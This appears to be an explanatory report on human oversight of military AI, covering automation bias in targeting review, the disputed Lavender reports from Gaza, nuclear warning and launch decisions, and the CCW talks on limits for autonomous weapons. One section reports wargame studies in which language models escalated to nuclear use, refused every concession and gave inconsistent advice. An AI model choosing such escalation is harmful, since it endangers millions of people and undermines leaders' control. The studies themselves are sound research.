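| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. People identifying birds could recognise many of the AI's mistakes. People looking for fake reviews did only slightly better than chance on their own, so it is not surprising that they often overruled the AI when it was right.

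The AI systems in these experiments are at least three years old, so the results are mostly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, but the pattern is still relevant. If AI is now better than people at more tasks, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, and a human veto will more often reduce average accuracy. However, the analysis does not give extra weight to the most harmful errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, in which case the comparison with people working alone is more useful.

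### Volume and deadlines

Armies want AI for targeting largely because it saves time and staff. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq War. The corps used 20 people, while the older cell had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These benefits are large, but they leave far fewer people to check a greater amount of output.

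Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, 20 of which are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 30% of errors when spending 20 seconds on each recommendation and 90% when spending five minutes. Suppose also that a method can flag the 100 most doubtful recommendations, and that these include 16 of the 20 errors.

| Review | Hours of work a day | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
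| 20 seconds for every recommendation | 5.6 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 minutes for every recommendation | 83 | 18 | 2 |
| 5 minutes for the flagged tenth only | 8.3 | 14 or 15 | 5 or 6 |

One person could do the 20-second reviews in a working day, but most of the errors would remain. The five-minute reviews would need about ten people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Reviewing only the flagged recommendations would take roughly one person and remove most of the errors, but only if the flag catches most of them. A tenth chosen at random would contain about two errors, leaving 18 of the original 20.

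Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. Suppose they reject 1% of them, however long each review takes. Reviewers who checked everything would reject about ten of the 980 correct recommendations. With 20 seconds per review, they would catch six errors and add ten, so there would be more mistakes than with no review at all. Five-minute reviews of everything would leave about 12 mistakes in total, and reviews of only the flagged tenth would leave about six.

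Flagging is not always best, because some mistakes are worse than others. In this example, reviewing every recommendation for five minutes each does less harm than reviewing only the flagged tenth if approving a wrong recommendation is more than about two and a half times as bad as rejecting a correct one, as it surely is for a decision to bomb a building. A commander with only one reviewer could instead act on at most the 96 recommendations that this person can examine properly in eight hours, but keeping control this way would mean giving up the other 904.

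Short deadlines make a careful review impossible, but they may not always increase automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that some researchers found people relied more on automation when time was short, while others found they relied on it less. Either response can be dangerous. If a warning system signals a nuclear attack, for instance, a hurried leader could believe a false alarm or dismiss a real one.

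### Reports of short reviews in Gaza

The best-known allegations of very short reviews concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, a nonprofit outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. His report relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, according to The Conversation. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their claims, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics of a militant they matched, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The sources said intelligence officers knew the system was only 90% accurate but spent just seconds verifying each target.

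In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. This check might catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but it would miss nearly every man who was not a militant. If the 90% figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

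The Israeli military (IDF) denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people the military could attack. Under its directives, it said, analysts must examine each target independently and expected civilian harm must be assessed individually. A copy of the statement in the AI Incident Database, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), begins with an additional sentence that calls some of the claims "baseless in fact".

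Outsiders have not been able to settle the dispute. The Guardian used the same sources as +972, so its article is not independent confirmation, and Fortune said it could not verify their claims. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, concludes that nobody can fully assess the reports unless the military gives full access to its systems. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike is probably wrong. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence human commanders were willing to accept.

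The length of the reviews is therefore unproven. The military's statement does not establish it either, because it describes what the directives require and gives no figures for how long analysts spent or how often they rejected a target. Those figures would be far better evidence about human control than the existence of a directive. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision may have been setting the threshold, and an analyst who followed it carefully could still have approved many wrong targets.

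### When oversight protects the system instead of the public

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by creating a false sense of security. If oversight does not reliably prevent the harms of algorithms, as he claims, then requiring it makes officials less worried about whether an algorithm is accurate or fair. It also lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms while avoiding responsibility for the results.

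The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator with little real control a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An analyst with 20 seconds for each target could easily end up in this position. The analyst's name would be on the approval, although someone else had chosen the system, the threshold and the number of targets.

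Green's conclusion depends on the claim that oversight does not work. The people who identified birds in pictures did improve on the AI, so requiring their involvement would have prevented errors. The argument is much stronger where nobody has measured what reviewers catch. Even then, removing the reviewer would not necessarily solve the problem, since an agency could run the same flawed algorithm with no human check. It would be better to make organisations show that their oversight works before they rely on it, and to hold those who designed the arrangement responsible if it does not work.

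### What helps

Organisations can start by giving people fewer, better-chosen decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend having the AI do only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better, but just three of the experiments they analysed divided the work this way. In those three, the combinations did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.22, but the result was too uncertain to rule out that they did worse. The approach also needs a reliable way to identify doubtful cases, because an AI that is confidently wrong may not flag its own mistakes.

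*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that people also resist bad advice better if they decide before they see the machine's answer. The reviewer must then do the whole task, so the machine saves little work. This approach makes most sense for a small number of high-stakes decisions. Explanations of the AI's answer require less work from the reviewer but are less dependable. The same paper reports that they can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on average.

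Independent information makes an answer easier to check. A reviewer who receives only the machine's summary of a drone video can tell whether the summary is coherent, but not whether it is true. With the video itself, or a report from a different sensor, the reviewer might discover that the machine is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to think critically about an algorithm's output and verify it independently. A second AI may not be independent enough to serve as a check. *Trusting the Tool* investigates whether language models that look for security flaws in code also rely too heavily on another program's assurances.

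The evidence on training is less consistent. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. The West Point results are more encouraging, but the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to military training, so the cadets might have done better because of the kind of people who enter West Point. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference. The results of Horowitz and Kahn also suggest that a short introduction to AI could backfire if it teaches people enough to trust the machine but not enough to question it.

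Practice on the task itself may be more useful than general instruction about AI. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* says it is well established that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. Doing so should also help people keep the skills they need to review the machine's output. In a targeting unit, analysts could work through some cases each week without the AI, though those cases would take longer.

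Finally, an organisation can test the person and the machine together. It can put recommendations with known errors into the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch, how many correct recommendations they reject and how long they take. Comparing these results with those of the machine alone would show whether the review reduces errors. The test has to resemble real work, including its pace and its low rate of error. If half the recommendations in a test are wrong, reviewers will be much more alert than on a normal day with 20 errors in 1,000. But a realistic test is slow, because reviewers have to check 1,000 recommendations to measure their performance on 20 errors.

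## Requiring a human decision before nuclear weapons are used

A targeting unit can measure how many errors its reviewers catch, but a nuclear force can test its judgement only in rehearsals, because no warning system has ever detected a real nuclear attack. The people who assess an alarm may have only minutes, and a mistaken launch could kill millions. Most nuclear-armed states have therefore promised that humans will stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The protection this promise offers depends largely on what happens before the decision.

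### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connects sensors to weapons in roughly six stages. Satellites and radars look for missile launches. Computers process the data and issue a warning if they find signs of an attack. Officers assess whether the warning is real, and the national leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons. If the leader gives the order, officers authenticate it by checking that it comes from someone entitled to give it. Launch crews then carry it out.

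States differ in who can decide to use nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone decides, according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020). In India only a political council can authorise nuclear use, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI study by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025). But Herbert Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that in every known case the order passes down a human chain of command. That chain is also supposed to prevent unauthorised launches.

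| Stage | Where AI could help | Whether a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detecting and tracking objects | Not for each signal |
| Warning | Merging data from many sensors | Unclear |
| Assessment | Resolving conflicts between sensors | Officers do so now, but states have not settled whether they must |
| Leader's decision | Preparing options | Yes |
| Authentication | Recognising people by their face or gait | Yes, in existing chains of command |
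| Launch | Maintaining missiles and planning routes beforehand | Yes, in existing chains of command |

Outsiders do not know how any particular state uses AI at these stages, so the table shows possible uses rather than current practice. Advance planning meets Lin's condition that people have time to review the output. For example, planners can use AI to look for a good flight path for a cruise missile and examine the result long before a war. For the same reason, Lin considers choosing targets in advance less risky than choosing them in real time.

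Using AI to merge sensor data during a crisis could bring a larger benefit, because faster processing might give the leader more time to think. But the officers who would normally catch a mistake have very little time to look for one.

The time available for a human decision depends partly on which weapons a state has. An enemy can target missiles in fixed silos, so a state may plan to launch them on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive. If the warning is false, the state starts a nuclear war by mistake. Lin notes that a state without such vulnerable missiles would not need to launch on warning, whether or not it used AI.

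Leaders also have less time to decide when an adversary is close. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, including at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister claimed that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody can exercise meaningful control over a nuclear decision in that time, however well the information is displayed. A state in this position keeps control only if its forces can survive the strike and its leaders can decide afterwards.

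### Two false alarms

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command post near Moscow when a new satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new equipment. Soviet investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds. Su and colleagues cite the incident to illustrate the danger of relying on warning systems that are immature or insufficiently tested.

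Petrov used his knowledge of what a real attack would probably look like, which was not in the satellite data. This shows that a person can correct a warning system in a way its designers did not anticipate, but it does not show how often people would do so. Another officer on the same shift might have reported an attack. We also cannot tell whether such a report would have led to war, because several people above Petrov could still have doubted it.

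In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a live computer in the US warning system, and screens falsely showed a large Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

Lin argues that an AI built to merge all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 exercise tape for a real attack. A realistic exercise contains the same signals that an attack would produce, so someone had to look beyond those signals to recognise it as false. This is persuasive if the AI receives the same contaminated data as everyone else. However, the tape affected the computers and not the sensors, so an AI with its own connection to the radars might also have detected the contradiction, perhaps sooner. The 1979 case is therefore better evidence for a separate source of information than for human judgement as such.

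The *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) from NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, counts dozens of such close calls since 1945. None led to a launch, which is encouraging but limited evidence of safety, because we would probably not be here to study one that had ended in a full nuclear war.

### What a second sensor adds

A warning of nuclear attack can, on its own, be probably false even when it comes from an accurate satellite. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a satellite detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. A warning from that satellite has only about a 1% chance of being real.

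Over 100 million such days, we would expect 100 attacks. The satellite would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The satellite is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that false alarms still greatly outnumber real ones.

If a radar were added that is just as accurate and fails for entirely unrelated reasons, the two systems would both detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. They would both give a false alarm on the same day only about once in the 100 million days. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real is therefore 98 out of 99, or about 99%. But waiting for both to report an attack means missing two attacks in 100 instead of one.

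This improvement depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose some of the false alarms come from a fault that affects both at once, such as an error in their shared software.

| Proportion of each sensor's false alarms due to a shared fault | Days with two false alarms, per 100 million | Chance that two alarms mean an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99% |
| 1% | about 100 | 49% |
| 10% | about 1,000 | 9% |
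| All | 10,000 | 1% |

A fault shared by both sensors removes most of the radar's benefit even if it causes only one false alarm in ten. An AI program that filters the data from both sensors can introduce such a fault. If it misreads a flock of birds or a corrupted file as an attack, it may report that satellite and radar agree when neither has detected a missile. A leader would then see two confirmations produced by the same error. A hacker who broke into the program could produce the same result, and NTI warns that the systems that detect attacks are vulnerable to hacking.

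AI can still improve the warning if engineers use it on each sensor separately. Suppose each sensor had its own program that cut its false alarms to a tenth. An alarm from the satellite alone would then mean an attack about 9% of the time instead of 1%, and two independent alarms would be even more reliable than before. But the programs would have to be truly different. Developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train them on, so two programs trained on the same simulations might make the same mistakes. It would be safer for at least one sensor to report to the officers without any AI in between.

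A leader can also contribute knowledge of the political situation, which matters as much to this calculation as the quality of the sensor. If a war is already under way and the true chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, the satellite's alarm alone means an attack about 91% of the time. But a frightened leader who overestimates the chance of attack will find a false alarm far too convincing.

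### Language models in nuclear wargames

Commanders may also want AI to suggest what to do about a warning. Researchers have studied how language models handle such questions by putting them in charge of imaginary countries. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study tested GPT-4 and other models of its generation, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

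In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne tested three later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two players acted as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

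At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76% of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only once because a model chose it. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Payne's counts include accidents, so some of the tactical use may have been accidental too. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

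GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Testing it only without a deadline could therefore have made it look much safer than it was.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on written scenarios about nuclear policy, asking each question five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, though models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

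Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it, which is still only half of Payne's figure. His models also faced an opponent who could provoke them, while Jensen and colleagues asked separate questions with no next turn.

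The more useful finding for a military adviser may be that the answers were unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same model a crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the model might give the opposite advice if asked again.

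These experiments cannot show how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. Payne's scenarios somewhat encouraged aggression, since one side had a risk-tolerant leader and some prompts included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. People did not do the same task in either study, so we cannot say whether a human would have been more careful. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a separate wargame without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive. None of these studies shows what a leader would do after reading a model's advice.

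The experiments show that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of its restraint in another. This is a good reason to keep such models away from the decision to use nuclear weapons and, if they help prepare that decision, to test them under the conditions of real use, including deadlines.

### The case for automated retaliation

A few people have argued for giving machines more authority. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the nuclear-policy specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin warned that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and respond. They proposed that the United States consider an AI system able to detect an attack and direct a response people had chosen in advance.

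The argument for automating retaliation rests on deterrence. An enemy may be tempted to strike first if it thinks it can kill the leadership before anyone orders retaliation. If retaliation is automatic, killing the leadership won't prevent it. An automated threat may also be easier to believe, because a leader who loses their nerve can't stop it from being carried out. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control.

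The title of Lowther and McGiffin's article refers to Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the Dead Hand. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system but rejected it. Perimeter relied on a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could send a launch order to the surviving missiles if leaders had activated the system, nuclear explosions had occurred on Soviet soil, and contact with the leadership had failed.

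Perimeter may even have made one kind of mistake less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway has less reason to launch in a hurry on an uncertain warning. However, the crew would have had little information beyond the signals they were meant to act on, so their control probably would not have been meaningful, even though they were in the loop. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could hardly deter an enemy who did not know about it.

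The strongest argument against automating a launch is that a false alarm would trigger an attack. Suppose a machine launched whenever the satellite and radar in the example above both reported an attack. It would start a war by accident about once every 274,000 years if the sensors were independent, but about once every 274 years if a tenth of their false alarms came from a shared fault. A machine that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, would be safer, but it would still depend on sensors and communication links that could fail or be attacked.

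States can also make retaliation credible in other ways. A submarine is hard to find, so its missiles can survive a first strike and leave leaders time to decide. Lin warns that AI could make submarines easier to detect, as do Su and colleagues. This would strengthen the case for faster retaliation, but states could still move or hide more of their weapons before resorting to automatic launch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre in 2019 and strongly supported military AI in general, rejected Lowther and McGiffin's proposal.

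### Why a person at the last step is not enough

A state can reject automated retaliation and still let AI shape almost everything its leader knows, as in the chain Lin imagines. A leader with automation bias would probably accept the AI's recommendation, and one who distrusted it would have no other basis for a decision.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want states to limit the risk of an accidental launch directly, an idea they borrow from the regulation of nuclear power stations. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation, and operators had some freedom in how to meet it. For nuclear weapons, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million per year.

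Analysts would estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram of how one failure could lead to another. Suppose that an AI program invents a missile attack once every ten years. Backup systems fail to correct it one time in 1,000, the officers who check the original data miss it one time in 100, and the leader then orders a launch one time in ten. Multiplying these gives

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000001,

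or one accidental launch in ten million years, right at the proposed limit. Now suppose that the officers see only the AI's summary and so never catch the error. The risk rises a hundredfold, to one in 100,000 per year, although the same leader makes the same final decision.

The example supports Saltini and Pan's claim that a human decision does not guarantee any particular level of safety, but their alternative is hard to put into practice. The probabilities above are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the chance that a terrified leader will believe a false warning. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods handle human and organisational factors poorly, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. An event tree can still identify which check matters most without an exact answer. The approach is more convincing for finding weak points than for producing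 a number to put in a treaty, and it gives states no reason to drop the human decision.

Some dangers come from AI systems outside NC3. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the other side might think a nuclear strike was coming. A person would still have to order any nuclear response, but the AI's attack would put that person under far more pressure.

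### What governments have promised

In 2022 Britain, France and the United States told the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

These statements cover different steps in the process. The US-China statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 wording also includes actions critical to informing that decision, which could extend to warning and assessment. Su and colleagues report that states have yet to specify which actions this covers. Britain has separately promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, which might mean only that an elected leader gives the order. If an AI program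 merges the sensor data and an officer forwards its conclusion, governments could disagree about whether a human controlled the assessment.

Russia's position is less clear. The commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility of doing so later. In October 2025 Su and colleagues wrote that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had not expressed a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues count Russia and India among seven nuclear-armed states that have promised human control "in some form", leaving out only Israel and North Korea. Their count relies on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The difference may reflect newer statements or a looser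 standard for what counts as a promise.

The American policy of keeping a human in the loop on the use of nuclear weapons has survived a change of president. In February 2026 a senior defence official told the Washington Post that it remained the department's policy, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Nuclear command and control*. Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to prohibit the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it did not become law. In its defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it left out the bill's ban on funding.

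Wider agreement has been harder to reach. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control. More than 100 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. In a paper submitted ahead of the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, warned that design flaws, biased data or misuse of AI could contribute to the use of nuclear weapons.

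Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the promise of human control because they worry it could make a human decision to use these weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues report that this objection led the United States to leave the principle out of the 2023 version of its declaration on military AI. The concern is reasonable, but a state can hold both that nobody should use nuclear weapons and that a machine should not be able to launch them.

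None of these promises prevents a government from changing its mind, and Lin argues that inspectors could not verify a limit on AI in nuclear command and control. The promises are still useful because they give officers and legislators a standard for challenging a new system, and a state that wants to avoid accidental war has its own reasons to keep its promise.

### What the rule costs

Requiring a human decision before nuclear weapons are used deprives civilians of almost none of AI's benefits, because no hospital, laboratory or business needs a machine that can order a nuclear launch. The military can still use AI for maintenance, for planning and for monitoring the people who handle the weapons.

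A stricter rule could require people to assess the original sensor data and not just an AI summary. Governments would then need more trained officers and separate communication links, and they would lose some of the speed that AI offers. Most of this expense and delay would fall on defence, with little effect on civilian uses of AI. Banning AI from warning systems altogether could make people less safe, since a good program might recognise a false alarm that tired officers would miss.

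The main drawback of requiring a human decision is that it can weaken deterrence. The decision takes time, and an enemy might hope to prevent it by killing the leader or cutting the communication links. This matters little for a country with well-hidden submarines, which can wait for an attack to end and still retaliate. It matters more for a country whose few missiles sit close to a hostile neighbour, and Su and colleagues see a significant incentive for Pakistan to use AI to respond faster.

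Such a country could deploy mobile launchers, protect its command posts or arrange for a successor to take over if the leader dies. These measures are expensive and may worry its neighbours, but they reduce the pressure to act on the first alarm. With automatic launch, the survival of the country and its neighbours would depend on that alarm being right.

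## Setting limits on autonomous weapons before they are released

An autonomous weapon chooses its targets from whatever its sensors find, so its user may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews points out. A leader who orders a nuclear strike, by contrast, knows which targets the missiles will fly to. Officers can review a list of targets recommended by an AI system, but not targets that an autonomous weapon has yet to find. Most of their control has to come before the launch, when they decide what the weapon may look for, where and for how long.

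### The limits in the December 2025 draft

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. By December 2025, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had a provisional draft, *Rolling text* (2025), detailed enough to show how control before launch would work.

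Take a drone that hunts air-defence radars, as Israel's Harpy does. The draft's limits might become instructions like these:

| Limit in the draft | Possible instruction to the drone |
|---|---|
| Type of target | Attack only a source of this radar's signal |
| Area | Search only inside one valley |
| Duration | Stop searching after 40 minutes |
| Number of attacks | Strike once |
| No significant change of mission by the system | If no radar appears, do not look for trucks instead |
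| Deactivation | Stop on command, or self-destruct when the time runs out |

The limit on duration matters because a commander's knowledge goes out of date. A valley that was empty at dawn may have refugees on its road by noon. The limit on the number of attacks matters most when the software consistently makes the same mistake. If it mistakes weather radars for military ones, a drone with ten small bombs might destroy every weather radar it finds, while a drone allowed only one strike would destroy just one.

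The draft would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to military objects. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC explains why it wants to limit targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank stays a military object, but a bus that becomes a lawful target by carrying soldiers may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon reaches it. Limiting targets to tanks would still not protect a crew trying to surrender unless the weapon could recognise surrender.

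The ban on changing the mission applies only to the system, so a person may still send it new instructions. The draft mentions real-time machine learning because a weapon that kept learning in flight could end up using a different definition of a target from the one its commander approved. The word "significantly" leaves room for argument. Switching from radars to trucks would presumably be a significant change and flying around a storm would not, but adding a second type of radar could be either.

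Autonomous weapons can be hard to deactivate because a stop command needs a working radio link, and armies want these weapons partly for places where links fail. The draft therefore accepts a timely way to deactivate the weapon, an automatic mechanism such as self-destruction, or both. A weapon with only a timer would comply, even though nobody could recall it after learning of a mistake.

Older treaties contain similar rules. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The CCW's amended protocol on mines, from 1996, limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft and artillery. At most one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and with a backup mechanism, at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The December draft has no such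 figures, so engineers could not use it to determine how reliable a timer has to be.

Under the draft, states "should" adopt the limits but are not obliged to. The firmer rule prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires. Limits help a commander comply with this prohibition, and how tight they must be depends on the circumstances. A commander with a well-tested weapon and good information about an empty stretch of sea might comply with loose limits, but would need much tighter ones to use the same weapon near a town.

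### What a smaller search area gains and gives up

Suppose that an army wants to destroy a mobile rocket launcher, and that civilian lorries which look like the launcher to the weapon's sensors occur at 0.05 per square kilometre. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres meets 0.5 of these lorries on average, and one that searches 1 square kilometre meets 0.05. If the lorries stand at random places, independently of each other, the chance of meeting at least one is

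1 − *e*^(−density × area),

where *e* is about 2.718. This gives about 39% for the larger area and 5% for the smaller.

The weapon may not attack every lorry it meets. If its software correctly rejects four lorries out of five, the average number it attacks falls to 0.1 in the larger area and 0.01 in the smaller. Cutting the area to a tenth prevents as many mistaken attacks here as cutting the software's false positive rate to a tenth. Unlike better software, a smaller area is a safeguard the commander can rely on without knowing the true error rate. If the army believes the software rejects four lorries in five but it actually rejects none, the weapon still attacks only a tenth as many in the smaller area as in the larger.

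How much a limit on search area reduces a weapon's military usefulness depends on whether the target moves. If a scout loses sight of the launcher and knows only that it can drive at 20 kilometres an hour in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of 1 square kilometre after 1.7 minutes, and anywhere in a circle of 10 square kilometres after 5.4 minutes. A weapon allowed to search 10 square kilometres can therefore arrive more than three minutes later than one limited to 1 square kilometre and still cover every place the launcher could be. If the more limited weapon arrives after 5.4 minutes, and the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the larger circle, the weapon will find it one time in ten. A launcher that isn't found may fire on a city, so the limit can also lead to civilian deaths.

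An army can recover part of this loss by keeping a second drone above the launcher or stationing weapons closer to the front, though both require equipment and put it at risk. A small search area barely reduces a weapon's usefulness against a fixed radar or a bridge, because the commander already knows where the target is.

Limiting the area alone is not enough. Suppose each lorry stays for half an hour on average before another replaces it somewhere else, keeping the density the same. A weapon that watches 1 square kilometre will encounter an average of 0.1 new lorries an hour, in addition to the average of 0.05 present at the start.

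| Search | Lorries met on average | Chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One weapon, one quick pass over 10 km² | 0.5 | 39% |
| One weapon, one quick pass over 1 km² | 0.05 | 5% |
| One weapon watching 1 km² for five hours | 0.55 | 42% |
| Ten weapons, each making one quick pass over a different 1 km² | 0.5 | 39% |

A weapon that spends five hours over a small area is slightly more dangerous than one that makes a single quick pass over a large area. Ten weapons with strict individual limits are together as dangerous as one weapon with a loose limit, so a commander of a swarm needs a limit for the whole swarm. The December draft refers to "the scale of the operation", which could cover swarms, but it does not mention them explicitly.

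The example also assumes the commander knows the density of civilian lorries. Limits on area protect civilians only if somebody has examined the area first. A square kilometre of a market town may contain more lorries than 10 square kilometres of desert, and an enemy who learns what confuses the weapon may park its launchers among them.

### What the September 2026 report removed

The expert group adopted its final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The report is non-binding, and the convention has 128 member states, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Human Rights Watch considers the report "significantly watered down" and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening it, but still regards it as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

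| December 2025 draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| States must consider the rules when they design and develop weapons | Final report omits design and development |
| Human control must ensure compliance with international law, and IHL in particular | Final report covers only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Commanders must have due regard for ethical considerations | Final report omits ethical considerations |
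| States may not make, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL, with a small exception for training and countermeasures | The chair deleted this on 3 September |
| Autonomous weapons should attack only military objects | Negotiators dropped this before August, according to the ICRC |
| The system should not significantly change its own mission | A version of this survived |

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, records why the rule on manufacture and transfer was deleted. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. He therefore left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia, which would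 have liked the text to address the transfer of autonomous weapons, warned that they might be diverted.

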